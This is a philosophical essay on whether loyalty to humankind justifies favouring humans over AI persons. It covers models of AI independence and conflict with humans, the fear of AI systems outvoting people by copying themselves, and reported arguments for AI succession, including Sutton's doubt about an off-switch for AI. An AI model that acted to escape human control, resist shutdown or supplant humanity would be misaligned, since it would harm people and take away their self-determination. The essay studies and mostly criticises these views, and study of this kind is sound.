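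They work for votes because a vote is a share in a common decision, and people can hold a share jointly. If an AI person makes nine copies of itself and each goes on to live its own life, it may be fair for each of the ten to have a tenth of a vote. But it would be unfair to give each only a tenth of a claim to rescue, just as it would be unfair to count identical twins as half a person each when their house is on fire. So sharing votes can keep AI persons from taking over parliament by copying themselves, but it doesn't help the official with too little electricity.

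Rights against harm give humans firmer protection. If nobody may kill an innocent person merely to benefit others, AI persons may not kill a human for her land, however many of them would benefit. But many philosophers who accept such rights think they can be overridden when enough lives are at stake. That rarely happens among humans, but it might happen often in a world with trillions of AI persons. The rights would then protect humans reliably only if the number of lives required were very high or rose with the population.

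### When the strong need nothing from the weak

Nations often keep their promises to one another for reasons that have little to do with morality, such as wanting to keep trading and fearing retaliation. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, the philosopher Aydin Mohseni (2026) argues that neither motive would protect humans from far more capable AI systems. He treats humans and AI as two parties dividing a fixed stock of resources.

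The case for trade is that AI may continue to need people. The economics writer Noah Smith, whom Mohseni discusses, thinks most people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI did everything better, because the supply of AI would be limited. The exception, he says, is that if people could turn energy into more computing, it might be profitable to starve humans and use the energy they would have consumed for computing instead.

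In Mohseni's model, trade stops protecting humans when an AI that cares only about its own output can produce more without them. Suppose that AI makes any resources in human hands ten times as productive, so humans need only a tenth of the resources to live as well as they did before AI. If the AI leaves them that tenth and they keep working for it, it can produce 90 per cent of what it could make with all the resources and human help. The fraction it could produce by taking all the resources and doing without human help measures its independence. If that fraction is 60 per cent, the AI does better to trade. If it is 95 per cent, the AI does better alone, and humans can no longer rely on trade to keep them as well off as they were before AI.

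Humans could still rely on threats, but these would weaken as the AI became more capable. In the model, a fully independent AI will leave humans their tenth only if it would lose more than a tenth of what it could produce in a conflict. If a strike destroyed ten power stations, an AI with fifty would lose a fifth of them, while one with ten thousand would lose only a thousandth. Mohseni assumes, but does not prove, that AI will become more independent. If new tasks for people kept appearing, trade might continue to protect them.

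The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that trade could keep the peace if AI systems had the right to own property and make contracts. Mohseni notes that they set aside the most capable systems, which "may simply not need anything from humans". He also mentions Barnett's argument that an AI with no need of humans has less reason to harm them. This is true of deliberate attacks, but such an AI could still harm humans incidentally, as palm-oil companies have destroyed much of the orangutans' forest without any hostility toward the animals.

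A shift in power may be more dangerous while it is happening than after it ends. A party that is growing stronger can promise to respect the weaker one, but both know that it could later break the promise with few consequences. The weaker party may therefore prefer to fight while it still has a chance, even though both would be better off with a treaty that held. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein thinks this problem is especially likely between humans and AI because AI capabilities may rise suddenly. They are also hard to measure, so the two sides may disagree about who would win. He recommends measuring capabilities better and capping how much they improve.

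States could face the same problem with one another. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could assure its adversaries that it would not trample them if AI gave it a decisive advantage. If they were certain that the United States would gain this advantage and that it wanted to use it against them, making a convincing promise would be difficult, though perhaps not impossible. If they were unsure, the promise would only have to reassure them enough to keep them from attacking first. Humans who were unsure what AI persons intended might accept a similar degree of reassurance, at least while they could still attack first.

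If neither trade nor fear protects humans, they must depend on AI persons caring what happens to them. Mohseni concludes that humans will then benefit in the long run only if AI's goals include their well-being. He adds that if systems that keep more for themselves spread faster, this concern will last only as long as someone reliably penalises them. Shulman and Bostrom suggest designing digital minds so that a large majority want to protect humans and will build successors that want the same. They admit that many people would object if parents designed their children's loyalties in such detail, but answer that whoever builds a digital mind has to give it some preferences and might as well choose good ones.

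This plan is in tension with universalist partiality, because humans would claim a right to favour their own kind while building other persons who would never want to use the same right. If partiality is only permitted, those AI persons would do no wrong by not favouring their own kind, just as a person does no wrong by giving her money to strangers. If it is a duty, as nationalists usually say, loyalty to humankind would lead humans to create a whole people who betrayed their own kind.

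## Whether AI systems could be members or heirs of the human community

A Moroccan nurse settles in Lisbon, learns Portuguese and after some years becomes a citizen. Any reason a Portuguese rescuer has to save a compatriot then applies to her too. National partiality is easier to accept because outsiders can become members. A nation also passes to people who don't exist yet, mostly the children of its members. If AI persons could join humankind as immigrants join a nation, or inherit it as children do, loyalty to humankind would sometimes be a reason to protect them. MacIntyre, Hurka, Miller and Williams did not ask whether a machine could belong, so applying their accounts to machines goes beyond what they argued.

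### Joining through work and culture

On Hurka's account, people are tied by the good they have done together. An AI person that had spent ten years in a Lisbon hospital, reading scans and talking to frightened patients at night, would have more of this history with its colleagues than those colleagues have with most other Portuguese people. Its training doesn't count in the same way, because a system that learned medicine from doctors' writing has benefited from their work without taking part in it, as people born after 1980 benefit from the end of smallpox.

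It also matters whether the AI person could have refused the work. If an enslaved woman nursed her owners' children for years, it would be grotesque for the family to call this something good that they all did together. The family would owe her at least compensation.

Copying causes a further difficulty. Suppose the hospital copies the AI person a thousand times after its tenth year, and each copy remembers the same nights on the ward. If remembering that history is enough to keep the tie, a nurse who had one old colleague now has a thousand, and each may expect her to help it before a stranger. It seems fairer to let the copies share one tie, as they might share one vote, while each keeps its own claim, as a person, to be rescued.

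AI systems that learn from human writing get something like an education in what Miller calls public culture. They may know more about a country's institutions and manners than most of its citizens do. Because they learn from many languages, they may even fit humankind better than they fit any one nation. But Miller also requires mutual recognition. AI persons would have to regard themselves as belonging with humans and be ready to make sacrifices for them, and humans would have to feel the same about AI persons.

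People can withhold recognition for bad reasons. In 1857 the United States Supreme Court ruled that black Americans could not be citizens, although they had helped to build the country and shared much of its culture. With AI, appearance could have too much influence. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, describe a Disneyland show starring ASIMO, a four-foot Honda robot with big dark eyes. Schwitzgebel found it so cute that he would have been very reluctant to shoot it, though he assumed it had no more feelings than a laptop. An AI with real feelings but a boxy body might get no sympathy. Schwitzgebel and Garza recommend designing AI systems so that people's reactions match what the systems deserve. Otherwise, people might admit charming machines to the human community while excluding AI systems that are persons.

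MacIntyre's patriots continue their nation's project and take responsibility for its past. AI persons might continue human medicine and music, but to be members in his sense they would also have to regard human history as their own, including the slave trade, and accept duties to repair the damage it caused.

MacIntyre's premise that children learn morality from a particular community gave a woman in Lisbon little reason to be loyal to humankind. It might give an AI person a better reason than it gives most human beings, because a system trained on writing from every continent comes closer than any child to learning morality from humanity as a whole. However, the company that makes the system then trains it further on the company's own rules.

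### Belonging by birth

Williams used "human being" to mean an animal of our species, and no amount of work or learning can turn a machine into one. People can become members of most nations by birth or naturalisation, but a biological species gains members only by birth.

Schwitzgebel and Garza think that giving weight to species as such makes a fetish of species. In their example, which resembles Savulescu's silicon neighbours, some members of a society are artificial, and neither they nor their friends know. It would be "a cruel moral mistake" to stop giving these people full moral concern once the truth came out. That is surely right, but a defender of partiality can give everyone full moral concern and still favour some people. The example is also persuasive largely because it involves friends. A woman who learns that her husband of thirty years came from a laboratory still has all her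 reasons to favour him. But a rescuer choosing between two strangers has no such history with either, so if he learns that one is artificial, he will think this relevant only if he cares about biological kind itself.

The AI person in the hospital may pass the tests of work, culture and a common project but fail the test of species. A newborn baby belongs to the species but has worked with nobody and knows no culture. The people of North Sentinel Island have a culture, but they share very little of it with anyone in Lisbon. Someone who bases loyalty on culture can include most babies because they will soon learn one, but that reason doesn't cover a baby who will die within a week, or the islanders. If shared culture is what matters, the hospital's staff should save their AI colleague before an islander. Many people who say they love humanity for its art and science would hesitate to do that,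 which suggests that part of their loyalty is to the species.

Like nations, humankind could offer membership both by birth and by joining, so that everyone born human belongs and others may join. This rule is coherent and includes every baby and islander. But loyalty to humankind would then give no reason to favour a human over an AI person who had joined.

### Who "we" are

Philosophers who study existential risks, which could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, often warn that AI might destroy "us". Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, asks whether "us" could include some AI systems. Writers on the subject often use such words loosely. Toby Ord uses "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agents that we give rise to. Hilary Greaves says that our successors evolving into a different species would not in itself be a concern.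 As Sauchelli points out, these philosophers need a definition of "us" wide enough to include some of our descendants but narrow enough to exclude a dangerous AI.

He thinks the answer depends partly on what kind of thing each of us is. Animalists hold that each of us is a living organism, so an AI without a biological body can never be one of us. On the psychological approach, each of us is a mind, so if surgeons moved a woman's brain into another body, she would go with her brain. If minds need living tissue, ordinary AI systems are still excluded. But if it matters only how mental states work and connect over time, some AI systems could count among us. In that case, we might not have died out even if only those systems survived.

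Sauchelli considers a compromise property, which he calls H. Something has H if it belongs to *Homo sapiens* or is another biological organism with the right relation to our species, which might include being our "cultural successor". Distant descendants who still enjoyed our books and improved our tools would have H. But H doesn't suit people who hope to upload their minds to computers, because they expect to survive without being organisms.

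It also has a strange implication in another of his cases, where the environment becomes so bad that people can survive only by gradually replacing everything but the upper parts of their brains with artificial parts. An animalist who relied on H would have to call this extinction, even if everyone kept their memories and plans. The psychological approach has odd implications too. If survival requires continuous memory, an event that erased everyone's memory would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone's body stayed alive.

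Sauchelli treats "we" as the sum of me and each of you, and sets aside the idea of a social group with a structure of its own. That suits his question, but it limits what we can learn about loyalty from his answer. The Portuguese and the Moroccans are the same kind of thing on any theory of what a person is, yet they are two nations. If each of us is a mind, so are the visitors from space whom Williams imagined, but nobody would count them as part of humankind on the day they landed. The psychological approach therefore removes one reason for excluding AI persons without giving a reason to include them. A reason to include them would have to come from a shared history, a culture or a line of descent.

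Sauchelli doubts that current AI systems could be some of us, because he is not convinced that digital systems can have the right sort of consciousness. He is also unpersuaded by Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who defines humanity as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing". She includes bodies because it may matter to us that human bodies continue. Sauchelli replies that this bodily kinship should guide our choices only if we have a strong enough motivation for caring about it. Williams would have said that we can care about it without further reason.

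### What makers owe to what they make

Some people who welcome AI succession describe AI systems as humanity's children. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines our "mind children". According to an article excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Richard Sutton asked whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When the journalist asked whether he would be at peace with AI systems that decided to wipe out humanity, Sutton said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA".

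Schwitzgebel and Garza also compare AI persons to children, but to work out what makers owe the AIs they create. They imagine a man who builds a robot with a humanlike mind for $1,000. The robot needs $10 a month to keep running. After two years he decides to spend the $10 on a magazine subscription instead. When the robot protests, he tells it to be grateful for the life it has had. Schwitzgebel and Garza compare him to Ana and Vijay, who raise a son happily for eight years and then kill him painlessly so they can buy a boat. The parents aren't entitled to kill their son just because he owes his existence to them.

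They conclude that people who make an AI person would probably owe it more than they owe to human strangers. An employer's duty to an employee is usually too weak a model. A parent's duty to a child is closer, except that an AI person might have mature judgment from the start. If the AI lives in a simulated world, whose owner can send disasters or bring back the dead, the best model may be a god's duty to its creatures. Whoever chooses an AI person's character must also take care not to doom it to pointless misery.

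If this is right, partiality can favour AI persons. An engineer who can save either an AI person she made or a human stranger may have more reason to save the AI. Her tie to the AI would outweigh her loyalty to humankind, just as a Portuguese woman's tie to the daughter she adopted from Morocco outweighs her patriotism when she saves her daughter before a Portuguese stranger.

These duties fall on particular people, however. Schwitzgebel and Garza mention those who build, buy or adopt an AI, and add that members of a society share responsibility if they knowingly or negligently accept policies that harm its AIs. A cleaner in Lagos who has no say in those policies is not a parent of everything a company in California builds, so humankind as a whole is not the parent, even if some humans are.

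The comparison with parenthood also gives little support to AI succession. Schwitzgebel and Garza say that makers should support an AI person or send it into the world with a fair chance of a satisfactory life. Parents who do this for a child don't also have to give her the house they live in. Sutton is right that parents may not switch off a disobedient child, but they may lock the medicine cupboard, and the police may arrest their adult son. Most parents also have human children who expect to live in the same world, and they would not be good parents if they left everything to a brilliant new child and turned the others out.

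### Immigrants, heirs and conquerors

Immigrants join people who are still there, heirs receive what others leave behind, and conquerors take things their owners still want. A culture can survive in all three cases. The Manchus who conquered China in the seventeenth century kept its civil service examinations, and their descendants mostly came to speak Chinese. Someone loyal only to human culture therefore has little basis for objecting to a conqueror who loves it, but someone loyal to human beings can object that conquest is not a legitimate way to inherit. Many legal systems similarly bar murderers from inheriting from their victims.

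The distinction matters for a proposal by Lavazza and Vilaça (2024). In *Human Extinction and AI*, they suggest creating robots as our "heirs" if climate change or an incurable virus is about to end humanity. Their model is Klara, the robot in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, whose owner wants her to take the place of a daughter who may die. They explain in a reply to Walter Glannon that they don't propose uploading anyone's mind. Some robots would learn to imitate particular people from their stories, pictures and recordings, and others would receive general knowledge of human life. An algorithm would help select their common traits, such as rationality and an aversion to harming others.

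Lavazza and Vilaça think that AI heirs of humanity would have more value than mere tools even if they were not conscious, partly because they would continue something human and partly because they might one day restart conscious life.

In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, Erler (2024) replies that people might do better to put the effort into preventing extinction. He accepts that a fallback is reasonable, but doubts that a world of unconscious successors would be worth much. He says few of us would want extra years as sleepwalkers, even if we became superb pianists or finished a novel that nobody would ever consciously read. He thinks we would have much stronger reasons to create conscious successors. If the people now alive could survive as those successors, he would call the extinction "benign", because the individuals would survive even though the species disappeared.

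Lavazza and Vilaça answered in *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors* (2024) that they want successors as an insurance policy and do not wish to hasten human extinction. They also suggest hybrid successors that would combine digital devices with brain organoids, which are small pieces of neural tissue grown from human cells. They hope this might bring the successors closer to consciousness, and it would also make them a little more like relatives.

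Marie Smith Jones, the last native speaker of the Alaskan language Eyak, helped a linguist record it before she died in 2008. A young Frenchman, Guillaume Leduey, later learned it from recordings and printed materials. He is in a sense an heir to her language, though not a relative, and he took nothing from living Eyak people. Someone loyal to humankind can accept AI systems as heirs of this sort, provided that preparing them doesn't make human extinction more likely.

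Lavazza and Vilaça are less convincing about a rogue AI that kills everyone. They suggest it might be a "super-successor", because humans would have created and educated it. They compare it to Cain, who killed Abel and had descendants both good and bad. Even if Cain's descendants were innocent of the murder, that wouldn't make Cain Abel's heir. Erler also doubts that such a system would have the qualities Lavazza and Vilaça want, since its makers would have designed it only as a tool.

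The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Should The Future Be Human?*, considers what AI systems would have to be like for him to accept them as successors. He asks whether they would be conscious, whether they would have art, philosophy and curiosity, and whether they would be distinct individuals. Millions of copies of one model might be more like a hive mind than a nation. These traits would make a successor good, but extraterrestrials who had never heard of us could have them too, so the traits alone wouldn't make a successor an heir of the human community.

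### Kinship, culture or neither

The argument over AI succession became more public in 2025 and 2026, partly because of the "Worthy Successor" symposia organised by the entrepreneur Daniel Faggella. The Center for Genetics and Society reproduces part of a report on one of them, held in a San Francisco mansion. Faggella thinks the goal of advanced AI should be an intelligence so capable and wise that we would gladly let it, instead of humanity, determine the future of life. Vox reports that at the New York symposium in September 2025, he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that might not be the best one to carry it. Brad Carson, a former congressman, told the audience that he wanted AI to remain a tool, and Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

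Faggella would accept a wise enough intelligence from another galaxy as readily as one made on Earth, so his argument does not depend on kinship or culture. He thinks it is a mistake to tie our moral hopes forever to "23 chromosomes". The AI researcher at the same event who took comfort in the human text inside AI systems was appealing to culture, while Moravec and Sutton appeal to kinship. These reasons can conflict. Someone who wants human culture to last should object if the successors forget it, but Faggella would have to accept that loss if they had found something better.

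Sigal Samuel, who wrote the Vox essay, answers that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us". Her view is close to Williams's, but she also thinks humanism needs a new form. Pope Leo has urged people to "remain profoundly human", which Samuel finds insufficient because human beings have never stayed the same. Farming changed the shape of our jaws, for example, and algorithms are changing what we pay attention to. She wants a humanism that can help people choose which changes to accept. Basing value on a relation to "us" rather than on fixed traits allows for change, but she then has to say how far "us" extends, which is Sauchelli's problem again.

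Many people in Silicon Valley hope to extend the human community well beyond our present species. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, complains that the label "AI successionism" hides a second group, who don't want AI to replace them but want posthumans to replace our species. They hope to become those posthumans by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, cites the investor Peter Thiel, who hesitated when an interviewer asked whether the human race should survive. Thiel then said yes and described a radical transformation of people's minds and bodies.

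This group claims a continuity closer than kinship, because its members expect to be there themselves. But a biologist at the New York symposium said that only a select group would make the transition. If a country's richest citizens moved somewhere better and left the rest to die, nobody would say that the nation had passed to its heirs.

Elon Musk once told Larry Page that he was on the side of humans, but his position now seems less clear. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres 2026) quotes his October 2026 post that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for "a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one. Many readers thought Musk was welcoming humanity's replacement, though he didn't say what should happen to humans afterwards.

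Jan Kulveit's LessWrong essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism* is mostly about why such views spread. People who build AI often know that it could be disastrous but also want to think of themselves as heroes. Kulveit argues that they can relieve this tension by seeing humanity's replacement as noble or inevitable. One reader fairly objected that it is bad form to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and that one could write a similar essay about people who worry about AI. Jaquet explains the preference for humans by tribalism, so both sides hold views with a suspicious origin, and neither can win the argument by pointing this out.

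Kulveit's direct objections, in an appendix, are more useful. He says that most people want their children to inherit the future, and that extinction would betray the generations who struggled to get us here. Both objections appeal to kinship, as does Panickssery's loyalty to a line of descent. The appeal to ancestors is weaker, because many of them struggled for a religion or a dynasty that their descendants have given up without feeling like traitors. Kulveit also says that successionists could mostly succeed only by force or trickery. That objection appeals to consent and would protect any group of persons. He allows that a much wiser humanity might one day choose to hand over some of its power.

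In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) objects that even the optimistic visions of the future leave little room for human self-determination. A man who builds AI at a large company told her that permanent rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option. Her objection relies on neither kinship nor culture, since human families and human culture could both flourish in such a future.

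The need for consent also limits who may name an heir. In 133 BC King Attalus III of Pergamon died and left his kingdom to Rome. Many of his subjects fought for a rival claimant, and the Romans needed several years to defeat them. An AI company that chose a successor for humanity would likewise be giving away what belonged to other people. Even a vote might not be enough. A majority can admit immigrants on everyone's behalf because the people who voted against it keep their homes and their votes, but it can't hand everything to heirs on behalf of living people who want to stay.
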